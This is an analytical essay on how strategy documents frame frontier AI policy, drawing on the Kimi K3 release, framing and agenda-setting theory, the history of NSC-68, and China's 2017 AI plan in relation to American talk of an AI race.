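# How strategy statements by governments and AI labs frame frontier AI policy

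## What a frame is, and how to tell whether a document has set one

Governments and AI companies publish strategy statements that set out what they want from artificial intelligence and how they mean to get it. These include national plans, presidential orders, speeches, open letters and essays by chief executives. Recent ones mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. Their writers disagree about what the main question is. Some see a race between countries, while others see a risk of human extinction, a problem of deterrence, or a question of how fast to develop AI. Researchers call each of these ways of describing the issue a frame. Frames matter to policy because each one makes some measures look obvious and others irrelevant.

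### One model, three descriptions

A Chinese release in July 2026 shows this on a small scale. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on July 16, and eleven days later it posted the model's weights, the files that let anyone download, run and modify it. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (ANI, *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026), but the model came first in a public ranking of front-end coding. One analyst put the general gap between Chinese and American models at three to six months (Liu, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, 2026).

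David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, described the launch as a race that America could lose. He blamed politicians and bureaucrats for banning data centres, piling up state regulations and pushing for federal agencies to approve models in advance. That diagnosis implies that the remedy is fewer rules. Others kept the race framing but blamed something else. The day after the launch, Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, recorded the investor Vinod Khosla blaming immigration policy and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioning a trillion dollars of American spending. The following week Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Claude Fable, meaning training K3 on the American model's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would consider sanctions for such conduct, as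 well as placement on the Entity List, the US register of foreign firms that face export restrictions. Moonshot denied the charge, and Liu found that most analysts thought it unlikely.

Government testers started instead with the model's hacking ability. On July 23 the British and American AI testing institutes published a joint study, which NIST posted as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a benchmark of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, K3 averaged 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. More awkwardly, K3's safeguards blocked none of this work. In one of ten attempts the model also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anyone who starts from these findings will ask for testing before release,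 better safeguards or training data with less dangerous material. Moonshot did the last of these in October, when it removed hacking material from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro. That model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5 for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Semafor's *View* column also raised safety concerns, but it called a ban unenforceable and advised preparing for a world in which powerful models without guardrails are free to download.

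For many users K3 was simply a cheaper product. It cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol (Los Angeles Times, *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley*, 2026). The technology chief of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, switched to it for everyday work within days. Curt Meinhold, who runs a small American company, said that more than 90 percent of people don't need the top American models, only "something good enough" (Los Angeles Times, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026). Nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban, according to a Chinese business report (中新经纬, *便宜90%，美国企业偷偷换上中国大模型*, 2026). Described this way, K3 is hardly a public problem, and the obvious response is to let buyers choose.

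All three descriptions can be true at once. They differ in which facts come first.

### Entman's four functions

Most later work starts from the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in order to promote a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Sacks's post does all four in a few lines. The problem is a shrinking lead, the cause is regulation, the fault lies with politicians and bureaucrats, and the remedy is "permissionless innovation". A frame need not do all four, though; Meinhold's remark points to a remedy but blames nobody.

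What a document leaves out shapes its frame as much as what it includes. Entman retells an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Each group read only one of two accurate descriptions of the first programme. Of those told that it would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 would die.

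Entman also argued that frames exist in the author's mind, the text, the reader's mind and the surrounding culture. A researcher can correctly identify a frame in a text and still have no evidence that any reader adopted the frame from it. Readers may skip what the author stressed, or seize on a passing remark because it fits what they already believed.

### How an issue reaches the people who decide

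Agenda-setting determines which issues and options decision-makers consider. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes it as an often contentious competition to shape the problems and solutions that later policy will start from. One example is the fight over whether K3 was a matter for the Treasury, for safety testers or for nobody.

John Kingdon's 1984 model of policymaking is still the usual starting point. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, it explains how policy is made when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often over years and before anyone has asked for them. The third is politics,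 including elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote a favoured proposal until they find a problem to attach it to.

K3 supplied a problem, and at least one proposal already existed, since the Entity List is decades old. Political support was divided, however. While the Treasury threatened sanctions, several American technology companies signed a joint statement on July 24 in support of open-weight models. Such division can close a window. Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, lists the failure of a single alternative to emerge among the causes of closure, along with the crisis passing and key people leaving.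 Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that whether a dramatic event opens a window depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it and how clear its causes are.

Kingdon's model is weaker at explaining why most policies hardly change for years. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, review "punctuated equilibrium" theory, which Baumgartner and Jones developed to explain both long periods of stability and sudden change. Governments can attend closely to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to small communities of specialists. Where one interest dominates such a community, it holds a "policy monopoly", which is protected by a simple, attractive image of the policy. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had the image of economic progress and technical expertise, and while that image held, pressure for change died away. Once opponents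 had associated reactors with danger and environmental damage, new committees, agencies and courts felt entitled to intervene, and small changes began to lead to larger ones.

AI policy fits this loosely. Heymans and Heyman (2024) observe in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* that self-regulation by companies long dominated the field, and big technology firms were seen as drivers of innovation. Yet within a week of K3's launch, the White House science office, the Treasury and the testing institutes of two countries had all become involved in what could also be described as one company's product release.

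Three more terms describe what a frame may lead to. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. International-relations scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea in the 1990s and stressed that securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Anthropic's policy head, Sarah Heck, moved in this direction by calling the alleged copying of Fable "industrial espionage" and a source of serious national security risks. This is much weaker than a claim about survival, but it presents a dispute between two firms as something that could warrant sanctions.

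A posture is a government's or company's general stance, such as racing, restraining or deterring. US export restrictions on AI chips for China express a posture of racing by holding the rival back. A doctrine is more specific than a posture. It is a settled set of principles for how an organisation acts in a class of situations. Moonshot moved towards a doctrine in October when it said it aims not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking capability. Whether this counts as doctrine depends on whether the company follows it when a release is commercially tempting.

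### How a document can change policy

Most strategy statements aren't binding, but they can still affect what officials do, most plainly by defining the problem. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, examines 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, think tanks and others in Europe and the United States. It treats frames as stories about what needs fixing and how, an idea taken from Martin Rein and Donald Schön. One such story in the documents was that a handful of large companies controlled AI and gave too little attention to what society needed. A reader who accepts that diagnosis is already close to accepting the remedy the documents propose, which is a more active state and more public participation.

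Authors can also frame an issue by limiting the options they discuss. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news carried plenty of argument, but only over two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Such omissions are easy to miss, so Ulnicane and colleagues, following the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, deliberately looked for them in the 49 documents they studied. Those documents offered few specifics on how to stop vested interests from capturing the new arrangements.

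Wording matters too, because officials write many speeches and memos and a ready phrase saves them time. The phrase also constrains whoever writes next. Entman, drawing on William Gamson, notes that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, discussed K3 two weeks after the launch, the conversation focused on how the United States could keep its technological advantage. Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, could take that starting point for granted, and presumably so could their readers.

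A published text also helps officials coordinate. Departments with different interests can all cite it and expect the others to know it, even if none of them would have written it quite that way. Research on technological hype, which Ulnicane and colleagues summarise, describes a slower version of this. As more people come to share an expectation about a technology, they turn its promises into guidelines, requirements and specifications.

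### Five checks

Whether any of this happened in a particular case is a question of evidence. Five checks cover most of it.

1. What did the authors rule in, and what did they rule out? The comparison should be with other proposals of the same date. If the authors left out an option that serious people were then advocating, and it afterwards dropped out of official debate, the text may have helped to narrow the field.
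2. Who adopted its terms? Uptake means that people other than the authors use the document's words, categories or proposals. Distinctive wording is much better evidence than common wording. Ulnicane and colleagues point to talk of AI as "the next space race" in 2017 and 2018, so an official who speaks of an AI race in 2026 could have picked up the phrase almost anywhere.
3. Which decisions cite or copy it? An order, a budget or a statute that repeats the text counts for more than a speech. Getting onto the agenda is also a different thing from adoption. Signé describes research that splits Kingdon's window in two, one for getting a proposal considered and another for getting it through, with different people at work in each. Schiff, who analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from the US government, found ethics all over the mission statements, while these broad commitments often failed to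 become specific policies.
4. Who contested it, and in whose terms? A counter-frame is a rival description that aims to displace the prevailing one. The day after K3's launch, China's president Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and no country's solo performance. That rejects the race as a description, whatever Beijing does in practice. An American critic who says that chip controls are a bad way to win has rejected only the remedy.
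5. What else explains the change? A technical surprise, an election, a lobbying campaign or a change of staff may account for a decision just as well as a document does. Commercial interest is the suspect that comes up most often with AI. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* passes on one columnist's view that Chinese advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms, because they strengthen the firms' case against regulation. Firms with that incentive would presumably have pressed the case whatever any strategy paper said. Proving motive is another matter. Heymans and Heyman found that scholars often allege political motives behind AI guidelines without a robust method for showing them.

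### Cause or symptom

A policy change that follows a document's publication is weak evidence of the document's influence. Governments often publish a strategy after months of bargaining between departments, and by then the text may record a consensus that its readers had already reached. In that case, policy would have changed in the same way even if the document had never been finished. One event may also have led to both the document and the policy change. A model like K3 can lead a think tank to start writing and a ministry to start drafting sanctions in the same week, and if the think tank publishes first, its paper will look like the cause.

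In the late 1960s, American press coverage of crime, public worry about crime and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, while riots swept many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues had good data on coverage, worry and hearings but concluded that nobody could say which was the primary cause, since each reinforced the others. The effect of a single influential report would be even harder to isolate.

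Officials can also cite a document because it fits what they already want, rather than because it influenced them. Signé summarises later work by Schiff on whether social media attention to AI moves the US Congress. Public attention led lawmakers' attention on AI's economic side but not on its ethics, although lawmakers were discussing ethics more and more. One reading is that politicians pick up the signals that match their existing priorities. If they treat documents the same way, a text quoted widely in government may be popular because it suited them.

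Drafts and internal memos are better evidence, because they can show what officials planned before they read the text. If a phrase or number appears in no source before the text and then turns up in an order, it can be traced back to the text. The most convincing case is a decision that went against what the same people had been preparing to do, with records of the argument that changed their minds. Such records are mostly closed for very recent documents, so judgements about them have to be more tentative than judgements about the 1950s.

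People also tend to study the documents that became famous, usually because large changes followed them, and looking only at those makes strategy papers seem far more powerful than they are. The US government's own list for 2016 to 2020, which Schiff used, has 63 strategic documents on AI, most of them now known only to specialists. NSC-68, the 1950 paper behind American Cold War policy, belonged to a long numbered series, and few people outside the field could name another paper from it. Comparing each famous text with forgotten ones that made similar proposals at the same time would correct this bias. Where nobody has done that work, the proposals officials ignored from a famous document can serve as a rough substitute, because they had the same authors, readers and publicity as the ones that succeeded.

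## NSC-68: the 1950 paper that set American Cold War posture

American officials, led by Paul Nitze, drafted NSC-68 in early 1950. Until 1950 the United States had contained the Soviet Union mostly through diplomacy and economic aid. Afterwards it relied on military strength, and the political scientist Benjamin Fordham points out that its military spending has never returned to the earlier level in real terms. The minutes and internal memos behind NSC-68 are now public, so historians can test its influence far more closely than anyone can yet test that of a document about AI. The National Defense University printed the main texts, with Nitze's recollections, in *NSC-68* by Nitze and Drew (1994).

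### Kennan's word

George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, had supplied the central idea four years earlier. On February 22, 1946, he cabled Washington a five-part analysis of Soviet conduct, which the State Department filed as *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State* and which is better known as the Long Telegram. He developed the argument in a July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article, signed "X", that popularized the term "containment". Kennan expected steady resistance to lead in time to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

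The term "containment" spread before people agreed on what it required. Kennan thought of it as political and diplomatic, and he told colleagues that two or three divisions of Marines could handle the military side. According to *Mr. X and Containment*, an article in *Slavic Review*, he was already worried in 1946 and 1947 about the "irrational alarm" of Americans who assumed that war was inevitable. NSC-20/4, the strategy that President Truman adopted in November 1948, also grew out of work by Kennan's planning staff at the State Department. NSC-68 copied the objectives of NSC-20/4 into its conclusions, keeping Kennan's goals but changing the means. By then Nitze ran the planning staff. Kennan had resigned as director on December 31, 1949 and stayed on as an adviser, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004).

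### From one weapon to the whole of strategy

On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than forecasters had expected. The following January he decided to keep studying whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and ordered his secretaries of state and defence, Dean Acheson and Louis Johnson, to re-examine American objectives "in peace and war" in light of the Soviet weapons. The National Security Council had only a skeleton staff, so Nitze's office did the work with some help from the Pentagon. The group first met on February 8 and circulated a draft within about two weeks.

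A new bomb had prompted the review, but Nitze's group focused mostly on tanks, ships and soldiers. They reasoned that once both sides had atomic weapons, the American advantage would shrink towards nothing and conventional forces would matter more.

According to NSC-68, the "fundamental design" of Soviet leaders was first to keep absolute power at home and then to secure the countries they already controlled. It said they believed this required constant expansion and eventually the removal of all effective opposition, which made the United States their main enemy. NSC-68 cast the conflict as freedom against slavery and stated that a defeat of free institutions anywhere "is a defeat everywhere", which implies that no country is too minor to defend.

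Kennan and Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, thought NSC-68 overstated the Soviet drive to expand. Bohlen ranked the spread of socialism a distant third among Soviet priorities, after power at home and control of the satellites. Nitze moved the wording closer to their view but, by his own account, never satisfied them. Kennan also denied that the Soviet bomb had changed much, writing in February 1950 that it "adds no new fundamental element to the picture".

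Some estimates of Soviet strength later proved badly inflated. The CIA's director credited the Soviet Union with about 175 combat-ready divisions, but intelligence officers later found that a third of these were at half strength and another third had only a skeleton staff. NSC-68 also used projections of Soviet bombs and aircraft to estimate that the Soviet Union might be able to do the United States extensive damage by 1954, which gave the programme a deadline. Nitze later insisted that the date marked a year of greater danger and was not a prediction of war.

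### Four courses of action

Near the end of the paper the drafters set out four things the United States could do.

1. **Continue current policies.** The Soviet Union would gain strength faster, allies would drift towards neutrality, and the United States would retreat under pressure. The drafters considered this isolation by default.
2. **Choose isolation.** The Soviet Union would soon dominate most of Europe and Asia, and Americans would have to give in or fight alone.
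3. **Go to war soon.** An atomic attack would not force the Soviet leaders to surrender, and their army could still overrun Western Europe. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant.
4. **Build up the strength of the "free world" rapidly.** The drafters headed this section "The Remaining Course of Action".

The build-up proposed in NSC-68 was drastic compared with what the government was doing in 1949, but it looks like a sensible middle course because the paper presents it after slow defeat, quick defeat and atomic war. NSC-68 called for much more military spending and military aid, higher taxes, and cuts in domestic programmes if necessary. It also called for covert operations to stir up revolt in selected Soviet satellites, and the eventual hope was to change the Soviet system from within.

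Negotiation and a smaller build-up also had supporters at the time. NSC-68 discussed negotiation at length but refused to count it as a separate course. It argued that Soviet negotiators could keep secrets and ignore public opinion, and that any settlement reached from a weak position would be a bad one. The senior officers who dealt with Nitze had at first wanted a smaller build-up, with a few more air groups and ships and a couple of divisions. NSC-68 said little about this option beyond warning that "half-measures will be more costly and more dangerous".

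Before the paper went to the president, Llewellyn Thompson, a senior official for European affairs, objected in his *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* that its conclusions did not follow from its analysis. He also objected that it recommended sharp increases without describing existing programmes or how far they fell short. Thompson suspected that "no very great increase" in spending was necessary, only a better use of the money, and he suggested that a high-level board examine the question. His complaint is hard to answer from the text, since a reader can't judge the proposed build-up without knowing what it would add to.

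### A paper written to persuade

Acheson later admitted in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was "to so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could decide and officials would carry the decision out (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). Nitze disagreed, saying in 1993 that the drafters had simply wanted to give the president a thorough, secret assessment.

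The records from 1950 support Acheson. At a meeting in March, Nitze said the group wanted "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state whom the group consulted, recommended "Hemingway sentences" and compared the task to selling useless goods in large quantities. Nitze said in 1953 that only one percent of the paper's information needed protecting, according to the NSC-68 chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of him. The government nevertheless kept the text classified until 1975, so until then the public could learn of its arguments only second-hand.

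NSC-68 also gave no cost estimate. Nitze said in 1953 that he was thinking of about $50 billion a year for defence and related programmes, but Johnson had promised Truman to hold the military budget to $13 billion. Acheson told the group to settle the policy first and deal with the cost separately. Nitze explained in 1953 that they would never have got the other signatures if the paper had included such a figure. Johnson walked out of a briefing on March 22, saying he did not want to hear the conclusions, and signed only after the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the three service secretaries had approved the paper. Some later readers have attributed the figure to the paper itself. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026), for example, describes a rise from about $13 billion to as much as $50 billion as the paper's "central recommendation".

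### From April to December 1950

Truman did not approve the paper when he received it. On April 12 he sent it to the National Security Council, asked which programmes it implied and what they would cost, and added his budget director and chief economist to the discussion. Estimates came slowly. The National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs* offered only a tentative list because several departments had not sent in their figures. The committee was still at work when North Korea attacked.

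| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 1949 | Truman approves cuts, a week after announcing the Soviet bomb | Military budget for fiscal 1951 falls from $15 billion to $13 billion |
| April 7, 1950 | Acheson and Johnson submit NSC-68 | No figure |
| June 25 | North Korea invades South Korea | |
| Summer | Truman asks Congress for more | $10 billion, plus $4 billion in military aid |
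| September 21 | The committee delivers its first estimate for all the programmes | $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953 |
| September 30 | Truman approves the conclusions of NSC-68 and defers the cost estimates | |
| December | Truman asks for more after China's counterattack in Korea | $16.8 billion |
| Fiscal 1951, final | Truman endorses the enlarged defence budget | $48.2 billion |

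### The paper or the war

These dates seem to favour the war as the cause. Every large request for money came after June 25, and participants remembered strong resistance to the cost until then. The war delayed action on the paper but also "clinched its acceptance", according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*. In Fordham's summary, the historians Samuel Wells and Melvyn Leffler give a similar account, in which the shocks of 1949 produced the paper, Truman balked at the deficits, and the paper stalled until the Korean War.

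Fordham disputes both parts of this account. He doubts that the Soviet bomb and the communist victory in China alarmed the government so much, because Truman cut the military budget straight afterwards and officials had for years expected the Chinese Nationalists to fall. Fordham also finds signs that Truman had accepted some rearmament before the invasion. Truman's aide Charles Murphy was preparing a major speech on it for early June. By the end of May the White House had dropped national health insurance from its list of urgent bills. On June 16 Truman gave Averell Harriman, a prominent supporter of the paper, a post that included coordinating its "implementation".

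Fordham attributes this to a change of staff. In 1949 Truman's chief economist, Edwin Nourse, had called large deficits "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". Nourse resigned that autumn, and Leon Keyserling, who thought the economy could bear much more, replaced him. Murphy recalled that when colleagues asked how much the country could afford, Keyserling would answer, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet." The State Department also persuaded Truman to move his frugal budget director, Frank Pace, to another job. The Budget Bureau then sent a more junior official, William Schaub, to the committee on NSC-68. He objected vigorously to the expense, apparently without effect.

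This is good evidence that Truman had stopped cutting by the spring of 1950, but weaker evidence of how much he meant to spend. In May he told budget officials that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think", which suggests he was not about to triple the budget. Congress was leaning towards further cuts, and Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether it would have agreed to rearm in peacetime. The war therefore better explains both the size of the increase and its passage.

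NSC-68's influence is easier to see in how the government spent the money. Most of the $4 billion in military aid was for NATO countries. In September the council's staff wrote that the end of the fighting in Korea would not appreciably affect their estimates. Truman would have paid for a war in Korea without a strategy paper, but rearming Europe at the same time was a separate choice, and NSC-68 had already made the case for it.

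It is less certain how far the text itself persuaded anyone. Nitze had worried about Europe's defences since the spring of 1949, so NSC-68 may mostly have given an existing group a common brief. Murphy is the clearest convert, since he remembered being so impressed that he stayed home for a day to study it. Pace reportedly read it too, and answered Nitze with figures on what the economy could support.

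The argument over NSC-68 continued after its approval. A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 1998* rejects the view that NSC-68 was a consensus document and describes the last of its successors, from January 1953, as a "confused amalgam" of both camps' positions. Late in Truman's presidency, Nitze complained that the government's programmes had never matched its stated objectives.

### Why a failing war strengthened the frame

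The public could not read NSC-68, so the paper alone cannot explain why so many Americans outside government came to describe the Cold War in similar terms. The political scientist Ronald Krebs studied that wider agreement in *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* (2015), which treats dominant narratives as stories that give events meaning and set the limits of legitimate politics. In *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall* (2015), he traced one such narrative over time by analysing yearly samples of newspaper editorials.

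Krebs found that the setback in Korea in late 1950, when Chinese troops were driving the American-led forces back, helped the Cold War story become dominant. His finding contradicts a common theory that such a story lasts until a large, unexpected failure discredits it. Conservative Republicans could have attacked the war as a waste of lives in a place of little importance. Instead, they blamed Truman for containing communism too inconsistently and leaving East Asia exposed. Because they criticized him in his own terms, the alternative view lost its most prominent potential spokesmen. Krebs argues that success gives politicians more room to depart from a dominant story, and he cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. His evidence from editorials shows how educated opinion presented the issue, but it is less direct on what officials privately believed.

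### What could happen again with another technology

A rival's early success led to an official review, and people who already wanted a bigger military used it to argue for one. Little of this depended on the physics of the hydrogen bomb, so a surprise in any technology could give a prepared group the same opening, especially if its members also write the list of options. Without misstating any facts, they can put their own proposal between two alarming alternatives, leave out a cheaper version and postpone the question of cost. Thompson's request for a comparison with existing programmes would be a useful check in any such case.

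The event that gets a strategy funded may also have little to do with the technology that prompted it. NSC-68 began with thermonuclear weapons, but North Korea's invasion with conventional forces made it politically possible to fund the policy. If a strategy then goes badly, opponents may entrench it further by complaining that the government is applying it too timidly.

NSC-68's 1954 deadline might be harder to reproduce in AI policy. It rested on projected numbers of bombs and aircraft, which analysts could at least try to count, but the same intelligence services had badly misjudged even something as visible as army divisions.

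## China's 2017 AI plan and the American belief in an AI race

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Americans who believe that the two countries are in a race have cited that goal ever since. NSC-68 relied on an American estimate of when the Soviet Union would become most dangerous. The 2030 date came from the Chinese government itself, although it was mainly a target for Chinese research and industry.

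### What the plan promised

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published *Full Translation*, an English version of China's 2017 AI plan, within two weeks of the plan's release. The plan's drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. They thought China was behind because, although it ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents, it lacked major original results, high-end chips and enough leading researchers. They planned to close the gap in three steps.

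| Year | Level China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control security risks |
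| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was worth roughly $150 billion at the time. At each date, the figure for related industries is about seven to twelve times the figure for AI proper, so the drafters expected most of the money to come from businesses connected with AI. The uses they listed include crop monitoring, traffic control, courts and care for the elderly. They also wanted AI to support military command and defence equipment, and to detect changes in the public's mood early enough to help keep society stable.

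The 2017 plan called for AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". It predicted that AI would eliminate jobs, invade privacy and unsettle existing law. Regulators were to supervise both the design and the use of algorithms, and to punish the abuse of data. The plan gave priority to studying AI's effects on employment and left social ethics for the longer term. It promised cooperation with other countries on shared problems such as "robot alienation", which presumably means machines behaving in ways their makers did not intend.

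### How such a plan works inside China

Central plans in China set goals and leave much of the detail to others. Under the 2017 AI plan, companies would have the main role in choosing which technologies to pursue, and officials would use public money to attract private investment. Departments and local governments would run trials, and Beijing would spread whatever worked. The Ministry of Science and Technology would host an office to advance the plan. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued a three-year programme for a "new generation" AI industry. *Translation*, by Triolo and Kania, is an English version of that programme.

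Alongside the full text, the translators published a commentary, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). In it Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden, argued that the plan was closer to a "Santa's list" of wishes than to a moonshot with one clear goal, and that some phrases were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He still advised readers to take it seriously, because officials had spent political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it.

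Two of his co-authors, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, considered who stood to gain from the plan and saw signs that the science ministry had shaped it. The ministry was losing influence and had linked AI to nearly every other programme it ran. They doubted that its planners would lead China's AI development, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The plan may therefore have directed growth that was already under way, which makes it hard to know how much of China's later progress to credit to it.

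### From a translation to an American commission

The commentary already contained two readings of the plan. Creemers thought it would be a mistake to see a "ploy for world domination" in a document mostly about domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. Elsa Kania, who wrote the final part, focused more on military uses and national competition, and concluded that China might surpass the United States. The plan's text supports both readings, but policymakers in Washington mostly adopted one closer to Kania's.

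Americans were suspicious of Chinese technology before the plan. The same commentary mentions a debate, already running in the summer of 2017, over whether to screen more Chinese investment in Silicon Valley. Companies also had their own reasons to raise the alarm. The most detailed account of their role is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. It repeats a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. Altman said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, and one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

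Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to the release of China's 2017 plan. Its first example is a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The passage Transformer quotes shares the plan's theme but does not mention the plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written no later than November 2017, makes a more direct connection, giving China's newly announced goals as an example of the real changes in strategy behind the talk of a race.

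The description of AI as a race gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2021), Congress created the commission in a 2018 defence bill to advise policymakers on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Axios reported in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) that the other 14 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. These firms had an interest in government spending on AI.

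The commission approved its final report on March 1, 2021, and Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented it to Congress eleven days later in *Joint Written Testimony*. They warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They recommended that the government double its non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and set up a technology council under the vice president. They also recommended that it keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics and coordinate with allies to control exports of advanced chipmaking equipment.

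The testimony describes China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win" but doesn't cite the 2017 plan or any other Chinese document. *Chapter 9*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's summary of the report's chapter on competition, attributes China's speed to "a constellation of AI plans" but doesn't name any of them. The commission's vice chair, Robert Work, came closer to citing the 2017 plan in an interview with Federal News Network, where he said China had a national strategy to surpass the United States as "the global AI hegemon" by 2030.

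The year in Work's answer almost certainly comes from the 2017 plan, but the goal has changed. A country can be the main centre of AI innovation without having power over any other country, whereas "hegemon" implies that power. Work's answer is still good evidence that Americans were drawing on the plan.

The commission was more careful in writing. It used the phrase "race for AI supremacy" in the executive summary of its *Final Report*, but only to say that this race was unlike the race to the moon. It opposed ending all research collaboration and technology trade with China and proposed a regular high-level dialogue between the two governments. It also said it did not want the United States to adopt a five-year plan or copy China's fusion of military and civilian research.

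### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The commission had asked for controls on the equipment nineteen months earlier. Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the key work on the restrictions to a few officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had served on the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House advisers on technology.

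A shared proposal and a shared member are fairly strong evidence that the commission influenced the controls. The evidence that the 2017 plan influenced them is much weaker. Transformer reports no official who cited the plan as a reason for the controls, and it gives other motives. OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown in 2020 how quickly language models were improving, and some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage. The plan probably influenced the controls indirectly, by giving the commission a rival with a declared goal. It also publicly acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, which was useful information for anyone who wanted to slow China down.

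### The case that Washington misread China

Critics of the race description say that the Chinese government has other goals for AI. Transformer's main evidence is the AI+ Initiative, which it calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The document is about spreading AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan does mention general AI, but says only that China will "explore" paths for developing it.

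China's spending also does not look like a race to AGI. A serious state effort to build it would require gathering the country's computing power in one place, which the government has not done. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long treated AI as an instrument and asks what it can do for the party's goals in five years' time. The 2017 industry targets are consistent with this, since most of the money in them is outside AI itself.

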